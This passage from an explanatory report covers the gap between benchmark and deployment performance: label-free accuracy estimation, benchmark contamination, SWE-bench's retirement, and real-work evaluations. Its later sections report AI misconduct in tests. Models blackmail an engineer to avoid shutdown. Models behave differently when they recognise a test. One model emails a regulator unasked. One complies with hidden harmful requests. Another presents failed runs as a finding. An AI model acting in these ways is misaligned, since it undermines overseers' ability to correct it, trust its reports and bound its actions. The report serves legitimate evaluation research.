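| iWildCam: animals | 5.0 | 12.1 | 4.5 |

On Camelyon17 and iWildCam, accuracy does not follow a tight line, and neither does agreement. Developers can check without labels whether agreement follows a line, so they get a warning that the other two methods don't give. Developers also don't need a large collection of networks, because saved copies from different stages of one network's training gave average errors of 2.2 and 3.6 points on two test sets. But the accuracy and agreement lines had matching slopes and intercepts only for neural networks, and nobody has explained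 why they match. The check also cannot detect a change in which labels are correct, because that change doesn't affect how often two networks agree.

### Where the label-free estimates fail

In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten label-free methods on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they measured the rank correlation between a method's scores for the models and the models' true accuracies. They called a method effective if the correlation was above 0.7.

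| Dataset | What is different in deployment | Thresholded confidence | Agreement | Effective methods, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| NICO++ | Backgrounds | 0.97 | 0.93 | 9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | New collection of pictures | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| iWildCam | Cameras | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| CelebA | Only blond men | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 |
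| CheXpert | Only women who are ill | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

Most methods did well on artificial corruptions, which earlier studies had used most often. The correlations show whether a method can pick the best model for a dataset, not how close its estimates are to the true accuracy. A method could rank the models perfectly and still overestimate every model's accuracy by 10 points.

The failures in the last two rows matter most because they occur where shortcuts do harm. In the CelebA training photos, most blond people are women and most men have dark hair. A model trained on them tends to classify blond men as not blond with high confidence, so its confidence doesn't help identify the errors. To check whether the narrowness of the groups caused the failures, Yu and colleagues tested five methods on one category of object at a time, without such a shortcut. The methods worked about as well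 as usual, so the shortcut seems to be the cause.

Some newer methods use information from outside the model. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that earlier methods take all their evidence from the model under test, whose biases make that evidence less reliable after a shift. It adds a second, general-purpose model as a guide. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) compares a detector's output with the mix of labels in the training data instead of the mix the detector predicted. Most of its estimated error rates were within 10 points of the true ones, but the method depends on the mix of labels staying roughly the same. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the model's confidence separately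 for each class. This helps when some classes are rare and makes it possible to estimate measures such as AUC as well as accuracy.

Developers may only want to know where a model will do worst. Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, tested this on tweets from 15 American cities and reviews of 15 kinds of product. They used a second model, in some tests a large language model, to predict which cases the original model would get wrong, and ranked the cities or products by the number of predicted errors. The rankings were more reliable when the true accuracies were far apart and when the predicted errors matched the real ones. Such a ranking can therefore identify a city where the model does very badly, but it is unreliable for ordering cities with similar accuracy.

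### Testing for a drop

*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model's accuracy on a user's unlabelled data is at most m points below its test accuracy. The developers compute twelve signals from the model's output, such as its confidence and the gap between its two highest scores. On a separate labelled set from P, they fit a logistic regression that turns these signals into the probability that an answer is right. They then average this probability over the test set and over the user's data. If a statistical test shows that the user average is at most m points below the test average, the result is "suitable". Otherwise it is "inconclusive", which can mean a drop in accuracy or too little data.

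Pouget and colleagues ran almost 29,000 experiments on FMoW with m = 0. In the 8,400 where accuracy was at least 3 points lower on the user's data than on the test set, the filter never returned "suitable". When accuracy was more than 3 points higher on the user's data, the filter returned "suitable" over 80% of the time. These experiments are far from independent because they reuse 46 batches of user data and three networks. The filter also covers only covariate shift, and its guarantee holds only if the estimated probabilities are about right on the user's data.

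A small labelled sample can correct for this. Suppose the estimates average 88% on the test set, where the true accuracy is 90%, and 86% on the user's data, where a labelled sample shows 80%. With m = 5, the uncorrected filter compares 86% with 83% (88 − 5) and could return "suitable", although accuracy has fallen by 10 points. The estimate is 2 points too low on the test set and 6 points too high on the user's data, an error that can't be measured without the labels. The corrected margin is 5 − 2 − 6 = −3, which raises the required average on the user's data to 91%, so the filter returns "inconclusive".

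### Replaying what changed

Developers can sometimes identify the kind of shift from information other than labels. Leest and colleagues use the example of a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If recorded listening time falls, subscribers may actually be listening less, and more of them will then leave. Or a step that combines two tables may have failed and filled in zeros, in which case subscribers are behaving as before and only the model's inputs are wrong.

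The researchers simulated both and estimated the model's F1 score for predicting who will leave. They compared importance weighting with optimal transport, which pairs each new record with similar old ones and transfers their labels. The table shows the average error of the estimated F1 score.

| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
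| Zeros replaced the activity data of half the subscribers | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method was accurate only when its assumption held. When both changes occurred, assuming no change gave the smallest error of the three.

Leest and colleagues therefore use the company's records of its data processing, which can show, for example, how often the step that combines the tables failed. They reproduce the fault at the same rate in older, labelled data, and match that data to the current subscribers by importance weighting on the variables the fault did not affect. Then they run the model on the altered data and score its predictions against the old labels. On the subscriber data with missing values, accuracy estimates were off by an average of 13.5 points when assuming no change, 4.9 with importance weighting alone, and about 3 with the combined method.

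The combined method had the smallest error in most comparisons, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers had added the faults themselves, and in the main experiments the method had correct information about which faults were present. Its errors grew when four faults occurred at once and the researchers left some of them out of the method.

They also simulated twelve weeks of use, in which each subscriber's label arrived after 37 days. The estimates were closer to the true scores than those from importance weighting, but they missed a sharp drop in the eighth week. The drop also occurred without the added faults, and it coincided with a near doubling of the share of subscribers who left. Leest and colleagues did not establish its cause. A company in that position would have learned that its model had failed only after the labels arrived.

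## How does the problem appear in large language models?

A large language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across much of the public web. Its developers then train it further on chosen examples and on tasks that a program can grade. They mostly measure the result with public benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions or tasks with a rule for grading the answers. A benchmark is not a random split of the training data, but its questions may still be in that data because researchers publish benchmarks on the web. The tasks that people bring to the model are also often very different from benchmark questions.

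### The formula with a benchmark in it

In the formula for the deployment gap, P is the distribution behind both the training data and the test set. For a language model those are two distributions. Let B be the one from which a benchmark's authors drew their questions, and A(B) the model's accuracy on new questions from B that its training data did not contain. A(H) is now its accuracy on further questions from B that are as common in the training data as the published ones, and that nobody used to choose the model. With B in place of P, the formula still holds:

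A(S) − A(T) = (A(S) − A(H)) + (A(H) − A(B)) + (A(B) − A(Q)) + (A(Q) − A(T))

Here it is for an invented coding assistant that scores 80% on a benchmark and completes 54% of a sample of one company's tasks.

| Term | Where it comes from | Example, in points |
|---|---|---|
| A(S) − A(H) | The developers released the version with the best score | 80 − 79 = 1 |
| A(H) − A(B) | Benchmark questions in the training data | 79 − 70 = 9 |
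| A(B) − A(Q) | The company's tasks differ from the benchmark's | 70 − 52 = 18 |
| A(Q) − A(T) | Sampling noise in the company's sample | 52 − 54 = −2 |

The third term includes disagreements about what counts as a right answer. For example, a benchmark may reject a working program because a function has an unexpected name. This is a concept shift, because the same program would be correct in use.

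The third term also includes the effect of training towards the benchmark. Training on thousands of tasks that resemble a benchmark's, without using any of its own, raises A(B) and may leave A(Q) unchanged. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, compare this to coaching a student for the SAT, an American college admission test. Such training probably makes the third term positive more often than not, because the later stages of training tend to resemble popular benchmarks more than they resemble any one company's work.

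### Benchmark questions in the training data

Contamination is the presence of benchmark questions or answers in a model's training data. It is a form of leakage, but a stricter split cannot remove it because benchmarks and models usually come from different organizations. Outsiders also cannot search the training data of most commercial models.

One way to measure contamination is to write new questions of the same kind. In 2024, researchers did this for GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school arithmetic problems. They wrote about a thousand problems by hand, matching the originals in style and difficulty, and called the new set GSM1k. Several families of models did worse on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time did about as well on both sets. The comparison works only if the two sets are equally difficult, which is hard to arrange, as the ImageNet replication showed.

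Another way is to compare the questions within a benchmark. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan of two benchmarks of short programming problems. Models did better on the problems that most resembled their pretraining data than on those that resembled it least, with gaps of 32% to 62.5%. Memorization may not explain the whole gap, because problems with many close matches on the web are probably common ones, which tend to be easier.

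### Detecting contamination from outside

Several methods are designed to detect contamination from the probability that a model assigns to a text, which tends to be higher for texts the model trained on. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three of these methods on 25 models.

LLM Dataset Inference tests whether a model was trained on a set of suspect texts. It compares them with texts that were certainly not in the training data, and checks whether the model shows systematically more signs of having been trained on the suspect ones. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference is for cases where no such unseen texts are available, and uses a second language model to write imitations of the suspect texts for the comparison. CoDeC puts another example from the same benchmark in front of each text and counts how often this lowers the probability the model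 gives the text. An extra example usually helps a model predict unfamiliar material but does little for material it has memorised, so frequent drops suggest that the model was trained on the benchmark.

Zarzecki and colleagues first used the Pythia models, whose whole training collection is public, so they knew which documents the models had trained on. They drew samples of 2,000 documents, about the size of a benchmark, both from parts of the collection used in training and from parts held out.

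| Method | Right verdicts, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 28 |
| CoDeC | 16 |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 12 |

CoDeC got its 16 by reporting contamination every time. The imitations for Post-Hoc Dataset Inference were poor because the second model had too few documents to learn from. Across the whole study, which also covered models with several stages of training, the methods were right in 201 of 335 cases (60%).

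Even the best method for detecting contamination is vulnerable to distribution shift, because it attributes any difference between the suspect texts and the comparison texts to training. If a benchmark's practice and test questions differ slightly in style, it can falsely report contamination. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that the most reliable evidence is still an open record of what the developers trained on.

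### Why OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified

Sometimes the problem is visible without statistics, because a model can recite the answer. SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives a model a real bug report or feature request from one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the code from before the fix. The model changes the code, and a program runs tests that the model has not seen. OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks, and in August 2024 published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. Announcements of new models came to routinely include scores on it.

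In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to stop too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives flawed tests and contamination as the reasons.

The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its earlier model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests require details that a correct solution does not need. One task is to make a diagram-drawing tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentions, so a working solution without a function of that name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check for features that the description leaves out. For example,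 one description covers a single bug, but the tests come from a change that fixed three.

To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. Each model questioned could reproduce the official fix, or exact wording from the description, for at least some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment in the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, given only a task's ID, wrote out the corrected rule for valid usernames.

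These two faults distort the score in opposite directions. The benchmark has 82 flawed tasks, or 16.4% of the total, so a model that solved only the other tasks would score 83.6%, not far above the best score of the time. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, worth 6.2 points. In one, the tests require a parameter called edit_only that the description does not ask for. In its written reasoning, the model mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of the software introduced it. A model that remembers a project's release notes can therefore pass a task that a better programmer without that memory would fail. Models near the top of the scale have few other tasks left to solve, and OpenAI concluded that further improvements increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training.

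OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, because the same questioning had found fewer and milder cases of memory there, and no model had produced a complete fix from memory. It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. The best models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the sound ones can contribute at most 70 points, so at least 10 of those 80 points came from broken tasks. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes, the problem engineers reported most often (9.4% of the benchmark). On others, a model may have guessed or remembered what the tests required.

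Similar faults seem to be widespread. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, graded one of the last eight benchmarks it reviewed "verified" and three "flawed". It could not judge the other four because too little information about them had been published (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Ganhotra objects that OpenAI published its findings on both coding benchmarks but not its label for each task, so nobody else can recalculate a score on the sound tasks alone. He argues that every leaderboard, including those for the private benchmarks that companies now cite in their announcements, should come with audit results and a second score for any cleaner subset.

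### Scores on benchmarks and scores at work

Even if nobody had trained on a benchmark and all its tests were fair, A(B) − A(Q) would remain, and estimating it would require testing models on tasks from actual use. Epoch AI's researchers did this by giving six models 11 tasks from their own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and grading the results against the standard they set for employees.

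In the October 2026 round that Hong and colleagues describe, the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues count that as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those pieces of work if a person had submitted it. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it limited the length of their answers so tightly that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. In general the models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that involve judgement. Benchmarks contain mostly clearly defined tasks, because a program has to be able to mark them, so they leave out much of what the models do badly.

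The next round, in November, included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combination of results from many benchmarks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's own tasks, 17 points less than Fable 5.2. No model met the employee standard on any task. With so few tasks, two or three could account for much of the 17-point gap.

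A different model came first on another set of work tasks. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law, although the model did badly in software engineering. These results need not conflict, since every employer has its own Q. Averaging over benchmarks also hides such differences. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee shows the earlier GPT-6 Astra ahead of Fable 5.1 on the overall index, 166 to 164, but behind it on the software benchmarks, 164 to 167. A software company that chose by the overall index would have picked the weaker model for its work.

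The choice of tasks can change scores far more than this. On GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of job tasks written by professionals, GPT-5.2 matched or beat the human work 74.9% of the time. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety, uses whole freelance projects, such as 3D models, animations and web apps. Its score is the share of projects in which human judges find the AI's work at least as good as a paid professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out, according to Human Progress' *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

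Average scores also don't show how much a model's results vary between attempts. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 Codex the instructions for a 2016 contest for statisticians, in which each entry was a single program that estimated the effect of a treatment in 7,700 simulated studies. The contestants' code had never been public, so the model was less likely to have seen it in training. Of the 20 programs the model wrote, three did not run, eight did about as well as the middle of the human entries, and none matched the best. Two were wrong by more than 100 billion standard deviations. A benchmark that scores one attempt as right or wrong would count either of these as an ordinary mistake. This was only one task, and stronger models have come out since.

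### Evidence that benchmarks track usefulness

As benchmark scores have risen, models have also become more useful. In February 2026 a researcher at Epoch tried to hand parts of his job to AI, which failed at all of them. By October, Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart in one try, so Epoch dropped that task from its tests and now partly automates the step in its daily work. The success rate on the Remote Labor Index has also risen quickly with newer models. In October, the two models that did best on Epoch's work tasks were at or near the top of its benchmark index.

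These are mostly trends over time, though, and any two things that improve every year will rise together. They support choosing this year's model over last year's, but they are much weaker evidence for choosing between two models from the same month, and the November comparison suggests the opposite.

A more direct test compares how systems rank on a public leaderboard with how they rank on hidden tasks. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) call the correlation between the two rankings predictive validity and argue that leaderboards should use it to rank systems. Their main evidence comes from a competition in which 149 teams built agents (programs that plan and use tools) to maintain industrial equipment.

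| Part of the competition | Teams compared | Correlation of public and hidden ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the work | 20 | 0.69 |
| Carrying it out | 13 | −0.13 |

The planning result is fairly good evidence that public ranks predict hidden ranks. The 20 teams had only eight different public scores, and these ties probably make the agreement look weaker than it is. Hidden scores were 11.3 points lower on average, so here too the public score was a better guide to the ranking than to the level. The second result is inconclusive because, with 13 teams, the 95% interval runs from −0.64 to 0.45.

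Patel and colleagues draw a more pessimistic conclusion, that rankings by a single overall score do not transfer to new settings. They would treat a correlation below 0.85 as support for this conclusion. That standard is strict, because a buyer can choose well between very different systems with a much lower correlation. They also cite Recht and colleagues as evidence that rankings do not hold under a modest shift, although the ImageNet models in that work kept nearly the same order. Their paper reports no new experiments, but it proposes useful ones, such as ranking agents on five types of equipment and checking whether the order holds on a sixth.

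### Training on the safety test

Developers measure safe behaviour, like accuracy, as a share of test cases, and it too can be better in testing than after deployment. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gave models invented dilemmas. In these, an AI agent can reach its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. The misalignment rate is the share of cases in which the model takes that option.

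Kutasov and colleagues first did the obvious thing and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on cases much like the test.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misalignment rate on the test |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 cases like the test, in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar cases, in which it also reasons about its ethics | about 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much text | about 1% |
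| Conversations in which a user has the dilemma and the AI gives advice | about 1% |

Training on cases like the test lowered the rate of misbehaviour on the test but not on separate automated audits, in which a second model explores many kinds of misbehaviour. In the formula, behaviour on B improved while Q stayed about the same. The test also stopped being a useful warning, because it no longer detected the wider problem that the model still had. The advice conversations look much less like the test and used only 3 million tokens (pieces of words), compared with about 85 million for the fourth row. The model trained on them also did best on the audits.

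Two released models were trained on cases like the test. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, although Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 also differ in other ways.

The scores also depended on details that should not matter. Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the model then relies on what it learned from the web, where many stories feature AIs that behave badly.

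A model can get a perfect score on such a test and still fail in rare cases. If it misbehaves in a share p of cases like those in the test, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. A model with no failures in 1,000 cases could therefore still fail in 0.3% of uses, or 3,000 times in a million, even if real use were exactly like the test. The audits are also imperfect. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes evaluations such as Petri, a widely used auditing program, as only proxies for misalignment in the real world.

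### Models that can tell a test from real use

Some models can recognize a safety test from cues that are absent in deployment, and their behaviour may depend on those cues. In a hypothetical example, a model misbehaves in 5% of cases when it sees no sign of a test, never misbehaves when it recognizes one, and recognizes 80% of tests. It would misbehave in 1% of test cases (0.2 × 5%) but in 5% of cases in deployment. Adding more test cases of the same kind would make the 1% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 5%.

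*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to make Petri's audits harder to recognize as tests. In these audits, one model invents a scenario and plays the user and the computer systems for the model under test. In earlier work, some models said they suspected a test in 17% to 21% of audits. When models compared an audit with a matching record of real use, they judged the audit less realistic 95% of the time.

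The first technique uses more computing time on each step of the audit. The auditor drafts four versions of its next message. A copy of the model under test criticizes each draft for anything that looks artificial, the auditor revises each draft twice, and the copy picks the version that looks most like real use. To measure the effect, the researchers showed the tested model pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and counted how often it ranked the audit as more realistic. If the model could not tell them apart, the rate would be 50%.

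| Model under test | Ordinary audits | Refined audits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

The second technique, for coding tasks, runs the tested model inside the same software that programmers use, such as Claude Code, so that its instructions and tools match real use. This raised the rate for Sonnet 4.6 from 9% to 21%, but for Opus 4.8 only from 2% to 3%. Using both techniques worked better than using either alone. Still, every model could usually tell the refined audits from real use when asked to compare them. Models probably notice tests no more often than this when they aren't asked, and noticing a test does not necessarily change how they behave.

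Misbehaviour rose for three of the models and fell for GPT-5.5 when the audits were more realistic. Sonnet 4.6 complied with harmful requests hidden in routine work, though it had refused blunter versions in ordinary audits. GPT-5.5 had scored badly in ordinary audits largely because it took drastic steps that nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator. The realistic audits rarely contained the stark situations that led to those steps. An unrealistic test can therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is in use.

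The refined audits also strayed further from the behaviour they were meant to examine, especially for GPT-5.5. When Ahlqvist and colleagues used a similar amount of computing on longer audits, they found more misbehaviour, but the audits were less realistic than the refined ones. They prefer longer audits for finding as many faults as possible in current models, which rarely seem to adjust their behaviour to a test. They prefer refined audits for models that might.
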